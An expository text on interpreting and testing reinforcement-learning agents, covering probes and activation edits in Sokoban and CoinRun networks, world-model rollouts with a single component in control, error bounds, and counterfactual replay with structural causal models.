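In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues used harder levels that require foresight. They trained several probes and gave each an F1 score, from 0 to 100, for how well it predicted the future. Then they edited the network along each probe's direction and counted how often the action changed as intended.

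| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1) | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicted slightly better than the one for the player's direction, but editing along either had almost no effect. A probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the policy uses the information the probe finds. The box result is better than it looks, because edits often failed when the change in behavior would have ruined the level. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the success rate rose to 82.5%.

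Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later inspected all 96 channels in the network's hidden state without using probes and identified 59 that store its planned route. High activity in one of these path channels at a square means that a box or the player will move from that square in the channel's direction. Editing the channels for the player's movement changed the action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. For boxes, the rate was only slightly higher, at 86.3% with the channels and 82.5% with the probe. They concluded that the earlier probes had mixed the path channels with others that merely correlated with the plan.

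The highest score, 99.7%, came from editing channels that hold only the next move. Editing them is close to editing the output, so the score is less impressive than it sounds. Ablating the path channels is a better test of whether the network relies on a stored plan, and it lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Ablating the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. Ablating a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

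The network also settles conflicts much as the warehouse robot does. In a constructed level with two equally good routes for a box, the channels for "down" and "right" both became active at the start. These channels suppress each other at the same square, so soon only the slightly stronger one remained active. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between them, both routes stayed active. A live run would have shown only the chosen route. The researchers found the same mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately. In the original network, 21 channels remained hard to interpret.

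### Predicting how an edited agent will fail

A correct account of a component should predict what goes wrong without it. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues tested this in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) on a network that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent avoids hazards and collects a coin. They looked for directions in one layer's activity that affected the network's estimate of its chance of success, and found some that responded to buzzsaws and to enemies moving left.

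To blind the agent to one of these features, they edited the next layer's weights using the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

where $v$ is the feature's direction. This removes whatever part of the activity lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. If the feature detects buzzsaws, the edited agent should run into more buzzsaws and otherwise play as before.

In tests over 10,000 levels, blinding the agent to buzzsaws increased the share of levels in which they killed it from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures from enemies and other causes barely changed. Blinding it to enemies moving left increased deaths from those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. Deaths from enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, but enemies in the game can turn round, so this isn't clearly an error in the account of what the component detects. These tests are unusually convincing because they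 checked a prediction about a single component against results in the target environment.

The recordings also revealed rules firing when they shouldn't. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background briefly registered as a coin, and the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98%. Another time, the agent's own crouching figure registered as a buzzsaw, and the estimate dropped from 94% to 85%. Neither mistake lasted long enough to affect the agent's actions, so watching it play would not have revealed either one.

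The same method may not find such interpretable features in every agent. When Hilton and colleagues trained the agent on only 100 fixed levels, they could interpret far fewer of its features, and these often responded to irrelevant background objects. They suspect that features become interpretable only when training is varied enough, but they call this highly unproven.

How often a component is active also doesn't show how much it matters. *Prism* (2026) studied game-playing agents that assign each state to a concept, which then guides the choice of action. Overriding the concept changed the action in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. The most common concept covered 33% of states, and replacing its moves with random legal ones lowered the win rate by 9.4%. Replacing the moves of a concept that covered 15.4% of states lowered it by 48.2%. For three concepts, random moves raised the win rate, but each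 concept was tested in 500 games, so a small gain could be chance.

### When other parts make up for the loss

Hilton and colleagues' edits did not completely blind their agent to buzzsaws, because the network had other ways to detect them. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent died from them in 32.2% of levels, far more often than the edited agent did with the buzzsaws visible. Further editing got only about halfway to full blindness before it damaged the agent's other skills.

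Redundancy like this can make the contribution formula give badly wrong results. Suppose the robot has a backup rule that also sends it straight to the charger, with a strength of 91 at 8% charge. If a researcher ablates the charger rule, the backup beats the spill rule and the robot still drives through the puddle. The charger rule's contribution is therefore 0, even though it was in control. The backup's contribution is also 0, because the charger rule wins without it. Only ablating both rules together shows that they cause the behaviour. The number of combinations doubles with every component, so researchers can't try them all in a large network.

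The backup rule was active all along, but some components in language models increase their effect only after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. Some later layers that normally reduce the leading word's score also reduced it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the compensation by subtraction. If a component directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. The score can also fall by more than 0.5 if the ablation makes later components work worse. The formula then attributes to the component damage that occurred elsewhere.

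One remedy is to ablate the main components first and then look for others whose ablation now has a larger effect than before. Those are likely to be the backups. The 70% figure comes from language models, and compensation may be weaker or stronger in networks that control robots or play games.

### Edits that create unfamiliar activity

The network was not trained to handle a researcher's edits. If an edit puts it in a state it would never reach by itself, its response may be weak evidence of how the component normally works. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that weak edits often failed to change the Sokoban player's move, while strong ones could make it act at random. They suspected that some failures occurred because they had edited the plan at one square while activity at the other squares still represented the old plan.

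To limit the damage, they made the smallest change that raised the probe's reading to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2} \max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

Here $h$ is the network's activity and $p$ is the probe's direction. If the reading is already at $\alpha$ or above, the edit does nothing. Bush and colleagues added the whole vector every time. Taufeeque and colleagues reported that they needed this more careful method to see any effect on hard levels.

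Their 2025 ablation of the path channels was similarly gentle. They cleared only what the channel carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute the channel's activity from the current board. This removed the stored plan but kept the activity closer to what occurred in training than holding the channel at zero throughout would have. Holding it at zero would have been a poor choice because the network uses negative activity in these channels to mark obstacles, so zero is itself a meaningful value.

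Interchange ablation also reduces the problem, because each inserted value comes from a real run of the network. But it can still create combinations that never occur, such as cheese-channel values from one maze with the walls of another.

### Policies that control robots

Researchers have recently applied these methods to much larger policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, changed the behaviour of two such policies by editing their activations, without further training. They tested one in simulation and the other on a physical arm. Edits can therefore work outside games, but the tests don't show whether an edit's effect in simulation predicts its effect on a real robot, because each test used a different policy.

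Interchange ablation needs a separate run of the network for every component, so the amount of computation becomes a problem at this size. A faster method, attribution patching, estimates a component's effect from how steeply the output responds to small changes in the component's activity. This estimate can be wrong. In the warehouse robot, lowering the charger rule's strength from 92 to 91 changes nothing, so the estimate would be zero, but removing the rule reverses the robot's decision. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) runs full replacements alongside the estimates to measure where the estimates are wrong in each of two robot policies.

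*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) sets a stricter test for such policies. It records a policy's activity during a successful run and inserts that activity while the robot is attempting a different task, or it keeps the scene fixed and changes the instruction. It counts a feature as a mechanism only if injecting it has the same effect in a full rollout. A change in the next action isn't enough, because the policy receives a new state after every move and may correct itself. The Sokoban player often returned to a better plan as soon as the edits stopped.

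## Rolling the world model forward with one component in control

A rule's effect on the next action is weak evidence of where the agent will end up. To find out what happens if the warehouse robot follows its charger rule, a tester has to roll the world model forward until the robot reaches the charger or runs out of power.

Oh gives the procedure for a whole policy. Testing a component changes only the second step:

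1. Encode the starting state in the form that the world model uses.
2. Choose an action, using either the whole policy or the component under test.
3. Predict the next state and a score for the step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon.
5. Do all of this many times from the same starting state and average the total scores.

With $N$ rollouts and a horizon of $H$ steps, the estimate is

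$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}\,\hat{r}^{(i)}_t$$

where $\hat{r}^{(i)}_t$ is the predicted score at step $t$ of rollout $i$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The score can be the training reward or anything else the tester cares about, such as 1 for every step on which the robot is upright and has charge.

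Averaging over more rollouts reduces random error but doesn't correct errors in the world model. If the model gives the robot a 30% chance of skidding, the share of skids will typically be about 5 percentage points away from 30% in 100 rollouts, and about half a point away in 10,000. If the real chance is 60%, adding rollouts still brings the estimate closer to 30%.

### A world model with a memory

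Dreamer is a series of agents that learn a world model from experience and then practise inside it. Its model is a recurrent state-space model, which represents the situation in two parts. One part, $m_t$, is a running memory. The other, $z_t$, is a random sample that covers what the memory leaves uncertain, such as whether the wheels grip. The model moves forward by updating the memory and drawing a new sample:

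$$m_{t+1} = f(m_t, z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} \sim \hat{p}(\cdot \mid m_{t+1})$$

The memory can retain information about a spill that has left the camera's view, and the sampling allows two rollouts from the same start to end differently. Small networks called prediction heads take both parts as input and output the expected reward, the chance that the episode continues, and a reconstruction of the camera image.

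During training, the model also receives the real image at each step and infers $z_t$ from both the image and the memory. Training moves the prediction made from memory alone closer to this inferred $z_t$, so that the model can keep predicting when there are no more images.

To start such a model in a hypothetical state, a tester has to invent a history as well as a scene. If the image shows 8% charge but the memory comes from a run in which the battery was at 60% a moment ago, the rollout starts with an image and a memory that contradict each other. A component that reads camera images also has to work from the reconstructed image at every step. If the reconstruction omits a puddle's shine, the spill rule won't fire, even though the rule itself is correct.

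A world model can reconstruct the starting state incorrectly, before it predicts any steps. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a Dreamer-style model on 200 simulated control tasks and studied where its predictions diverged from reality. In one kind of failure, the model reconstructs an unfamiliar maze with the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from the training data, so the rest of the rollout takes place in the wrong maze. A tester can catch this by decoding the starting state and comparing it with the intended one.

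### Alone, ablated or strengthened

Different ways of testing a component in step 2 can give different answers. At 15% charge, the robot's charger rule has a strength of 85, below the spill rule's 90, so the whole policy goes round the spill.

If the charger rule acts alone, the robot drives straight through and arrives with 13% charge, provided the wheels grip. If the tester ablates the charger rule, the robot still goes round, because the rule wasn't in control. If the tester adds 10 to the rule's strength, the rule outweighs its competitor by 95 to 90 and the robot drives through.

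Ablating the rule shows how much the agent's present behaviour depends on it. Raising its strength shows what would happen if the rule gained influence, perhaps through further training, but other rules could still override it in some states. Letting the rule act alone shows what it leads to when no other rule can override it.

The result also depends on how long the intervention lasts. Suppose the robot is at 8% charge and the tester ablates the charger rule only until the robot is past the spill. The robot takes the long way round and reaches the charger with 1% left. If the rule stays off for the whole rollout, nothing sends the robot to the charger, and it may go back to carrying boxes until the battery dies.

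The set-up in which the component acts alone is the hardest to define. The charger rule has a strength of zero above 20% charge, so it recommends nothing there, and the tester has to stop the rollout or hand control back to the whole policy. A handful of channels inside a network doesn't choose actions at all. One workaround is to take the action to which the component contributes most, using the ablation formula for $C_h(a, s)$. But that measures the component's influence within the network, which may differ from what it would do without the rest of the network.

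### Predicting a whole sub-policy in one step

In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced options, which specify when a sub-policy starts and stops. An option consists of the states in which it can start, a policy to follow, and a condition for stopping. The charger rule becomes an option if it can start when the charge is below 20% and stops at the charger.

A model of an option skips the steps in between. If option $o$ starts in state $s$ and lasts $k$ steps, where $k$ may be random, the model predicts

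$$R^o_s = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad P^o_{s,s'} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^k \Pr(o \text{ stops in } s' \text{ after } k \text{ steps})$$

The first quantity is the reward collected along the way. The second describes where the option ends, giving less weight to endings that take longer. A tester can then get the result of the whole trip to the charger from one prediction instead of a chain of twenty.

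Researchers now call such predictors jumpy models. *Leveraging Jumpy Models for Planning and Fast Learning in Robotic Domains* (2023) learned one together with a set of robot skills, to avoid the errors that build up when a model chains single-step predictions. It didn't predict the result of every action sequence, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with length and most of them do nothing interesting. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) predicts the states that many ready-made policies lead to, over a range of horizons. Planning with these predictions worked better than planning action by action, especially on long tasks.

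A jumpy model has two drawbacks for testing a rule. It predicts where the robot ends up but leaves out events along the way, such as a skid. It also needs training data in which the robot behaved as the option would, and there are few such examples for a rule that other rules usually override.

### How small errors add up

If a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99, regardless of what came before, a 50-step rollout is correct at every step with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61. For 200 steps, the probability is about 0.13.

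A rollout can contain a mistake and still end well, so the error in the average score often matters more than individual mistakes. The usual guarantee on this error is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on exploration. It compares the same policy in the real environment and in the model. It assumes that the two share their states and actions, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the model's error stays below a fixed limit $\varepsilon$ in every state. The model's error here is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the model and the real environment assign to any event at the next step.

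Take a limit of 0.02, a discount of 0.95 and a model that gets the rewards themselves right. After $t$ steps, the two distributions over states can differ by at most $0.02t$, so the expected reward at that step can be wrong by at most $0.02t$. Adding up the discounted steps gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, t\,\varepsilon = \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.02}{0.05^2} = 7.6$$

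The highest possible value is 20, for a reward of 1 at every step forever. A 2% error per step could therefore shift the estimate by more than a third of the full range.

This is too pessimistic, as Lobel and Parr (2024) show in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. After 50 steps, $0.02t$ reaches 1, and from then on the sum counts more probability as misplaced than there is. They instead track the probability on which the model and the real environment still agree. This shrinks by at most 2% per step, so at least $0.98^t$ of it remains after $t$ steps, and the bound becomes

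$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)} = 20 - 14.5 = 5.5$$

No tighter upper bound on the error can hold under the same assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case where the error equals this bound. In the warehouse version of that case, the real robot earns a reward of 1 on every step forever, while the model wrongly predicts a 2% chance of permanent breakdown at each step.

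Most modelling errors do less damage than an imaginary breakdown, since an agent can often recover from a wrong turn. But the error bound grows quickly as distant rewards are given more weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, the maximum value is 100 and the estimate could be off by 66.

Comparing two rules is harder than evaluating one. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that choosing the option with the higher estimate is sure to be right only if the true values differ by more than twice the largest possible error. If each estimate can be off by up to 5.5 points, the two rules' true values would have to differ by more than 11 points out of 20. In practice some errors cancel, because a small error in predicted battery drain affects both routes, but an error about wet floors doesn't cancel because it affects only the route through the spill.

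Measured errors also vary much more than a single limit suggests. In the predictions that *MEND* (2026) examined, a few parts of the scene accounted for a disproportionate share of the error, and the error grew as the rollout got longer. Hansen and Wang found that errors were concentrated in states that were rare in the training data, often at the edges of the region the recorded agents had visited. The lemma's assumption covers every state, so an average error of 0.02 on recorded states doesn't satisfy it. The error in a rare state could exceed the supposed worst case.

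### States the whole policy never visits

This is a particular problem for components, because the recordings used to train a world model usually come from a whole policy. A component in sole control soon takes the agent to states that those recordings don't cover.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the simulation lemma that reflects this. Its bound has one term for the model's error and another for how far the tested policy departs from the policy that collected the data. At 15% charge, the whole policy always goes round the spill, while the charger rule alone always drives through it. This is the largest possible departure, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing about what happens next.

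In *What model does MuZero learn?*, Jinke He and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on MuZero, an agent that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games by planning with its own learned model. They trained agents on three simple tasks (balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout) and compared the model's predicted rewards with the real ones. Even for MuZero's own policy, the errors grew steadily from close to zero over short horizons up to the longest horizon they tried, which was five or ten steps.

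They also tried every possible sequence of four actions, or eight in the pole-balancing task, and ranked the sequences by how likely MuZero was to choose them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error. The pattern seemed to get clearer with more training, possibly because the policy became more predictable and the data less varied.

In another test, He et al. let MuZero's search explore without the network's usual suggestions about which actions to try. The search now failed completely in two of the three games, and in the pole task it did much worse than the same search with a perfect model. They concluded that the suggestions normally keep the search to actions for which the model is accurate.

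Searching for plans with high predicted rewards is especially likely to find places where the model is wrong. Testing a single rule is somewhat safer because the rule isn't chosen for its high predicted rewards. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that a learned simulator may be good enough to rank policies but unsafe to optimise them against. However, He and colleagues ranked action sequences without a search and still found larger errors for unusual behaviour.

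Newer models have a related problem. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested five kinds of world model on new combinations of familiar states and actions. In one task, the training recordings showed an agent pushing a T-shaped block, so the agent nearly always moved towards the block when far from it. The test required the agent to move around while avoiding the block. The positions and movements were all individually familiar, but a model trained on the pushing task did badly.

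They explain this with a shortcut that a model can learn from such recordings. If the policy $\pi$ nearly always takes the same action in a state, the model can predict the next state well without using the action at all:

$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s, a) \approx \sum_{a'} p(s' \mid s, a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)$$

The right-hand side describes what usually happens in state $s$, whatever action $a$ the tester supplies. This could invalidate a test of a component. Suppose the staff have always recharged the robot before it fell below 10%, so the recordings contain spills and straight driving but never straight driving through a spill. The tester gives the charger rule sole control, and its action is to drive straight on, but the model predicts that the robot will turn aside as usual. The tester then wrongly concludes that the rule makes no difference.

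A simple way to check whether a world model is ignoring actions is to change the actions it receives. Nam and colleagues kept the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with others, and measured how much the prediction changed. In all four environments, the prediction changed less where the expert's behaviour was most uniform. Hansen and Wang shuffled the actions between examples instead. If the model's error barely rises after shuffling, the model is ignoring the actions.

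A model that responds to actions may still predict their consequences incorrectly. Nam and colleagues also gave some models the true positions of all objects, which ruled out mistakes in reading images. When the new task required precise contact with an object, prediction errors often rose by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Errors rose far less, and sometimes not at all, when the agent only had to move through free space. So the robot's route round the shelves is probably much easier to predict than its skid on the oil.

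Other results are more encouraging. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), which introduced Dreamer 4, tested a model on two regions of Minecraft for which its training data included no actions. Its predictions reached 76% of the image-similarity score of a model trained with all the actions. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026) trained new policies entirely inside models of 26 Atari games, using data derived from an expert policy. Their median score in the real games was 0.770, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

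A policy that learns from scratch has to pass through many states that an expert would avoid, so Kim's models must have been useful in at least some of them. But only the finished policies, which were fairly good, played the real games, so the score doesn't show whether the models correctly predicted what happened to bad policies. A tester needs those predictions to be correct to spot a harmful rule. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) compared two models used to evaluate robot policies and found that one produced convincing rollouts but failed to penalise poor actions.

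These experiments all tested whole policies or sequences of actions, rather than putting a single component in control. But the same errors should occur when a component in control departs sharply from the usual policy.

### Shorter rollouts and warning signals

The simplest way to limit compounding errors is to keep rollouts short. The model-based survey notes that some researchers keep rollouts in a learned model below about ten steps for this reason. If each step has a 0.99 chance of being right, all ten steps are right about 90% of the time.

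Short rollouts miss many consequences because they arrive later. With a discount of 0.95, the first ten steps carry only 40% of the total weight, and a robot 20 metres from the charger may not have reached it within those steps. MuZero's search deals with this by ending each short rollout with a learned estimate of all future reward. That estimate would be unsuitable for a component test, because it predicts the reward if the usual policy takes over from there.

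Another approach is to train several models on the same data from different random starts, and distrust the rollout where they disagree. Their predictions should be similar where data are plentiful, but can differ more where data are scarce. Hansen and Wang get a similar signal from a single model by sampling several predictions for the same state and action and measuring their spread. They divide the spread by how much the scene normally changes, because otherwise fast-moving scenes would always be flagged as unreliable.

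They use two other warning signals. One decodes a predicted state into an image, encodes the image again and measures how far the result is from the original prediction. The other measures how much the prediction changes while the model is refining it. Across 9,000 test sequences from the training tasks, all three signals rose with the actual error.

Agreement among the models is weaker evidence that a prediction is right than disagreement is that it is wrong. If the recordings never show the robot driving through a spill, every model in the group can learn the same shortcut and predict the same detour. Repeated samples from a single model can agree on a wrong prediction for the same reason. Such warnings can also be imperfect. *MEND*'s detector scored 0.80 at best, meaning that it ranked a faulty prediction as more suspicious than a sound one about 80% of the time, where chance would be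 50%.

### Models that are right only about value

A model can also leave out details that don't matter. The colour of a pallet has no effect on whether the robot reaches the charger, so a model that gets it wrong can still evaluate the robot correctly. Value equivalence makes this idea precise. A model $\hat{p}$ is value-equivalent to the real environment $p$, for a chosen set of policies $\Pi$ and value functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

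$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat{p}}[V(s')]\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}[V(s')]\Big]$$

for every state $s$, every policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every function $V$ in $\mathcal{V}$. In words, looking one step ahead with the model gives the same value as looking one step ahead in reality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a small model can meet this standard for a restricted set of policies and still be inadequate as a general model of the environment.

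That restriction is serious here. If $\Pi$ contains only policies that always go round spills, a model that treats wet floors as dry can still be value-equivalent, but it is useless for testing a charger rule that drives through spills. To be safe, the tester would have to include in $\Pi$ the behaviour of the component and of its ablated and strengthened versions.

MuZero is the best-known similar agent. Its model learns to predict rewards, values and the actions its search chooses, without having to predict images. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) used the theory of value equivalence to explain MuZero's training method. But He and colleagues found that training towards value equivalence doesn't guarantee it, since the model made growing errors even about the policy that had produced its data. They caution that their findings may not apply to agents with additional training objectives.

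Such a model is also awkward to use for probing, because its internal states need not correspond to anything a tester can read. If it predicted a low value for the charger rule, a tester couldn't tell whether the robot had skidded or run out of power. A component that takes camera images as input couldn't run inside the model unless someone trained a decoder to produce the images.

### Filling the gaps in the data

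In most environments, the recordings can't cover every combination of states and actions, but they may not need to. Nam and colleagues point out that each part of the next state may depend on only a few variables. The robot's battery drain depends mainly on its load and how far it drives. If the recordings cover those well, a model that has learned the right relationship can predict the drain on a route that isn't in them. Wheel grip depends on the floor and the robot's movement together, so the recordings need examples of driving on oil. The model must also have learned the right relationships, and good predictions on the recordings don't prove that it has.

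Hansen and Wang address this by collecting the missing data. Their system proposes several courses of action, rolls each one forward in the model, and carries out the one with the strongest warning signals in the live environment. With as few as 50 real trajectories, they could adapt their model to entirely new environments. Those environments were simulators, where a failed run does little harm. To get the same kind of data for the charger rule, the warehouse staff would have to let the robot drive through real spills at least a few times before they could rely on the simulation.

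## Holding chance fixed to ask what would have happened

Even a world model whose probabilities are all correct may be unable to explain a particular past delivery. Suppose the spill rule fires one afternoon, the robot takes the detour, and the boxes arrive late. The staff want to know whether the boxes would have arrived on time if the rule had not fired and the robot had gone straight.

Ordinary rollouts can't show what would have happened that afternoon, because they draw new random events at every step. The late arrival is evidence about that afternoon's circumstances, such as when the order came in and where the forklift was. Rollouts don't use this evidence, so they simulate afternoons that began the same way, most of which went differently.

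### Replaying one episode

A structural causal model makes it possible to use that evidence. It treats the next state as a fixed function of the current state, the action and a hidden variable:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t)$$

The hidden variable $u_t$ stands for everything else that affects the outcome. Once its value is known, each action has only one possible outcome. A structural causal model, unlike an ordinary world model, specifies what each action would lead to under the same circumstances.

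Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, applied such models to agents that act over many steps. The method has three steps, which Pearl named abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the hidden variables from the record of the episode.
2. Change the one decision in question and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the model forward again with the inferred values.

Suppose the detour takes 9 minutes, the direct route takes 7, and only the time between the order and the deadline is left to chance. In the log, the robot took the detour and arrived one minute late, so the order must have come in 8 minutes before the deadline. The tester replays the trip with the same 8 minutes but on the direct route, and the robot arrives a minute early.

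If the log records only "late", the tester can infer only that the robot had less than 9 minutes. Suppose the robot has at least 9 minutes on 60% of afternoons, between 7 and 9 on 10%, and less than 7 on 30%. The detour then fails on 40% of afternoons. The direct route would have worked on a quarter of those, so there is a 25% chance that it would have worked on the afternoon in the log.

A tester can use the same steps to test a component of the policy. Buesing and colleagues treat the policy as one of the model's functions, so the tester can replace $\pi$ with $\pi_{-h}$, the policy with the spill rule ablated. If the policy makes random choices, the tester should hold those fixed too, which is easy if the software saves its random numbers.

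If the whole episode took place in a simulator, the tester can save and reuse the simulator's random numbers as well. This isn't possible for an episode from a real warehouse, where there are no random numbers to save. Each number has to belong to a particular event, such as the forklift's position at 14:05. If all events draw from one sequence, a longer trip uses up more numbers, and every later event gets a different one.

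### Two routes and a missing link

The 25% answer depended on missed deadlines being the cause of failure. In a different warehouse, the robot always has enough time, but a single forklift sometimes blocks its way. The forklift is on the detour on 40% of afternoons, on the direct route on 30%, and somewhere else on the rest. The detour still succeeds 60% of the time and the direct route 70%. But if the detour failed, the forklift was on it, so the direct route was clear and would certainly have worked.

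The table shows 100 afternoons in each warehouse, along with a third in which delays on the two routes are independent.

| Source of luck | Both routes work | Only the detour works | Only the direct route works | Neither works | Chance that the direct route would have worked, given that the detour failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time left before the deadline | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Separate delays on each route | 42 | 18 | 28 | 12 | 70% |
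| One forklift | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 100% |

If $q$ is the probability that both routes would work, the chance in the last column is

$$\frac{0.7 - q}{0.4}, \qquad \max(0,\ 0.6 + 0.7 - 1) \le q \le \min(0.6,\ 0.7)$$

So $q$ lies between 0.3 and 0.6, and the answer lies between 25% and 100%. *WorldKernel* (Rovai, 2026) limits $q$ in the same way for any two success rates.

Trials of each route can't narrow this range. The robot takes one route per afternoon, so a trial never shows whether the other would have worked too. A million trials would confirm the 60% and the 70%, which are the same in all three warehouses. Sending two robots at once, one down each route, would show how the two routes' outcomes are linked, as long as the robots met the same conditions and didn't get in each other's way. Better records would also help, such as a camera image of the forklift on the detour, which would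 settle the question for that afternoon.

A single predicted answer can easily hide uncertainty about a counterfactual. Rovai asked a language model counterfactual questions about 300 structural causal models. When the data allowed a range of answers, the language model still gave a single number, which was outside the range for 28% of the causal models.

### Assumptions that select one answer

Buesing and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing an environment in which the link is known. They used a version of Sokoban that hides each square's contents from the player 90% of the time. The rules leave nothing to chance once the layout is fixed, so the layout determines what would have happened under any other policy. They gave their model the true rules and trained it to infer the layout from a recorded episode.

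They then evaluated other policies on the inferred layouts. Layouts inferred from full 50-step episodes gave accurate estimates of how well each policy played. Layouts the model generated from scratch were often unsolvable, and the estimates based on them were far off. Training on the inferred layouts also produced better policies, a method the researchers call counterfactually guided policy search.

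This was a favourable test, because the model was trained to infer the layouts with access to the true ones. Buesing and colleagues warn that bad inference can result in blaming the agent's action for something the environment caused, which makes the alternative action look too good. A tester who failed to infer the forklift could blame the spill rule in the same way.

In most environments, some chance remains even when the state is known. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed a mechanism that can turn any world model with discrete outcomes into a structural causal model. It draws a random number $g_j$ for each possible outcome $j$ from a Gumbel distribution, and the outcome with the highest total occurs:

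$$\text{outcome} = \arg\max_j \big[\log P(j \mid s, a) + g_j\big]$$

With this distribution, each outcome is selected with exactly the probability the world model assigns it. To replay an episode with a different action, the tester draws random numbers that would have produced the recorded outcome, then reuses them with the outcome probabilities for the new action.

The robot is late on the detour if the random number for "late" exceeds the one for "on time" by more than $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, which happens 40% of the time. On the direct route, the gap has to exceed $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85, which happens 30% of the time. So in 25% of the cases where the robot is late on the detour, the gap is too small to make it late on the direct route, the same answer as before.

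This agrees with the deadline story because Gumbel-max models satisfy a condition called counterfactual stability. The recorded outcome can change to another one only if the new action multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than it does the recorded outcome's. Going straight on makes "on time" more likely and "late" less likely, so the direct route would have worked whenever the detour would have, which excludes the forklift. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data can't show whether the assumption is true.

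They tried the method on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They recorded 1,000 courses of treatment under a good policy, removed blood glucose and diabetes from the records, and trained a new policy on what was left. Standard methods of evaluating a policy from records rated the new policy above the old one, although the new one was much worse. The counterfactual estimate was just as optimistic on average.

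The individual replays were more useful. In about 10% of the records, the patient died but the model predicted that they would probably have lived under the new policy. Oberst and Sontag examined one such patient and found that the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. The model had no glucose data, and it had learned that patients whose other vital signs were normal usually went home once treatment stopped. The counterfactual prediction was wrong, but examining it revealed a dangerous flaw that the average had hidden. This supports using replays to choose cases for review, but gives no reason to trust their predictions.

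### Ranges instead of single answers

A tester who doesn't want to assume a link can report the whole range. *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (2021) gave a general method for finding the tightest possible range when every observed variable has finitely many values. The method is hard to compute because each value of the hidden variable corresponds to a table of what every action would do in every state. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are $10^{40}$ such tables.

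Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, found formulas that give the range directly when the model includes the full state and no hidden cause affects more than one step. Their method ran 4 to 251 times faster than the Gumbel-max method. They also used the ranges to choose policies by how well they perform in the worst case.

Without further assumptions, the ranges can be too wide to be useful. In one small example from Lally and colleagues, the probability of reaching a state could be anything from 0 to 1, while the Gumbel-max model gave 0.65. That was higher than the ordinary probability of 0.6, even though the state had been reachable in the recorded episode and hadn't occurred. Lally and colleagues argue that an outcome that was possible but didn't occur shouldn't become more likely in the replay. Adding this principle and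 counterfactual stability narrowed the range to a single value, 0.6.

Applied to the two routes, the principle limits the answer to 70%, because the detour could have succeeded and didn't. But in the forklift warehouse, a failure on the detour makes it more likely that the direct route would have succeeded. A warehouse with one forklift is ordinary, so a tester needs to know something about the warehouse before adopting even this reasonable principle.

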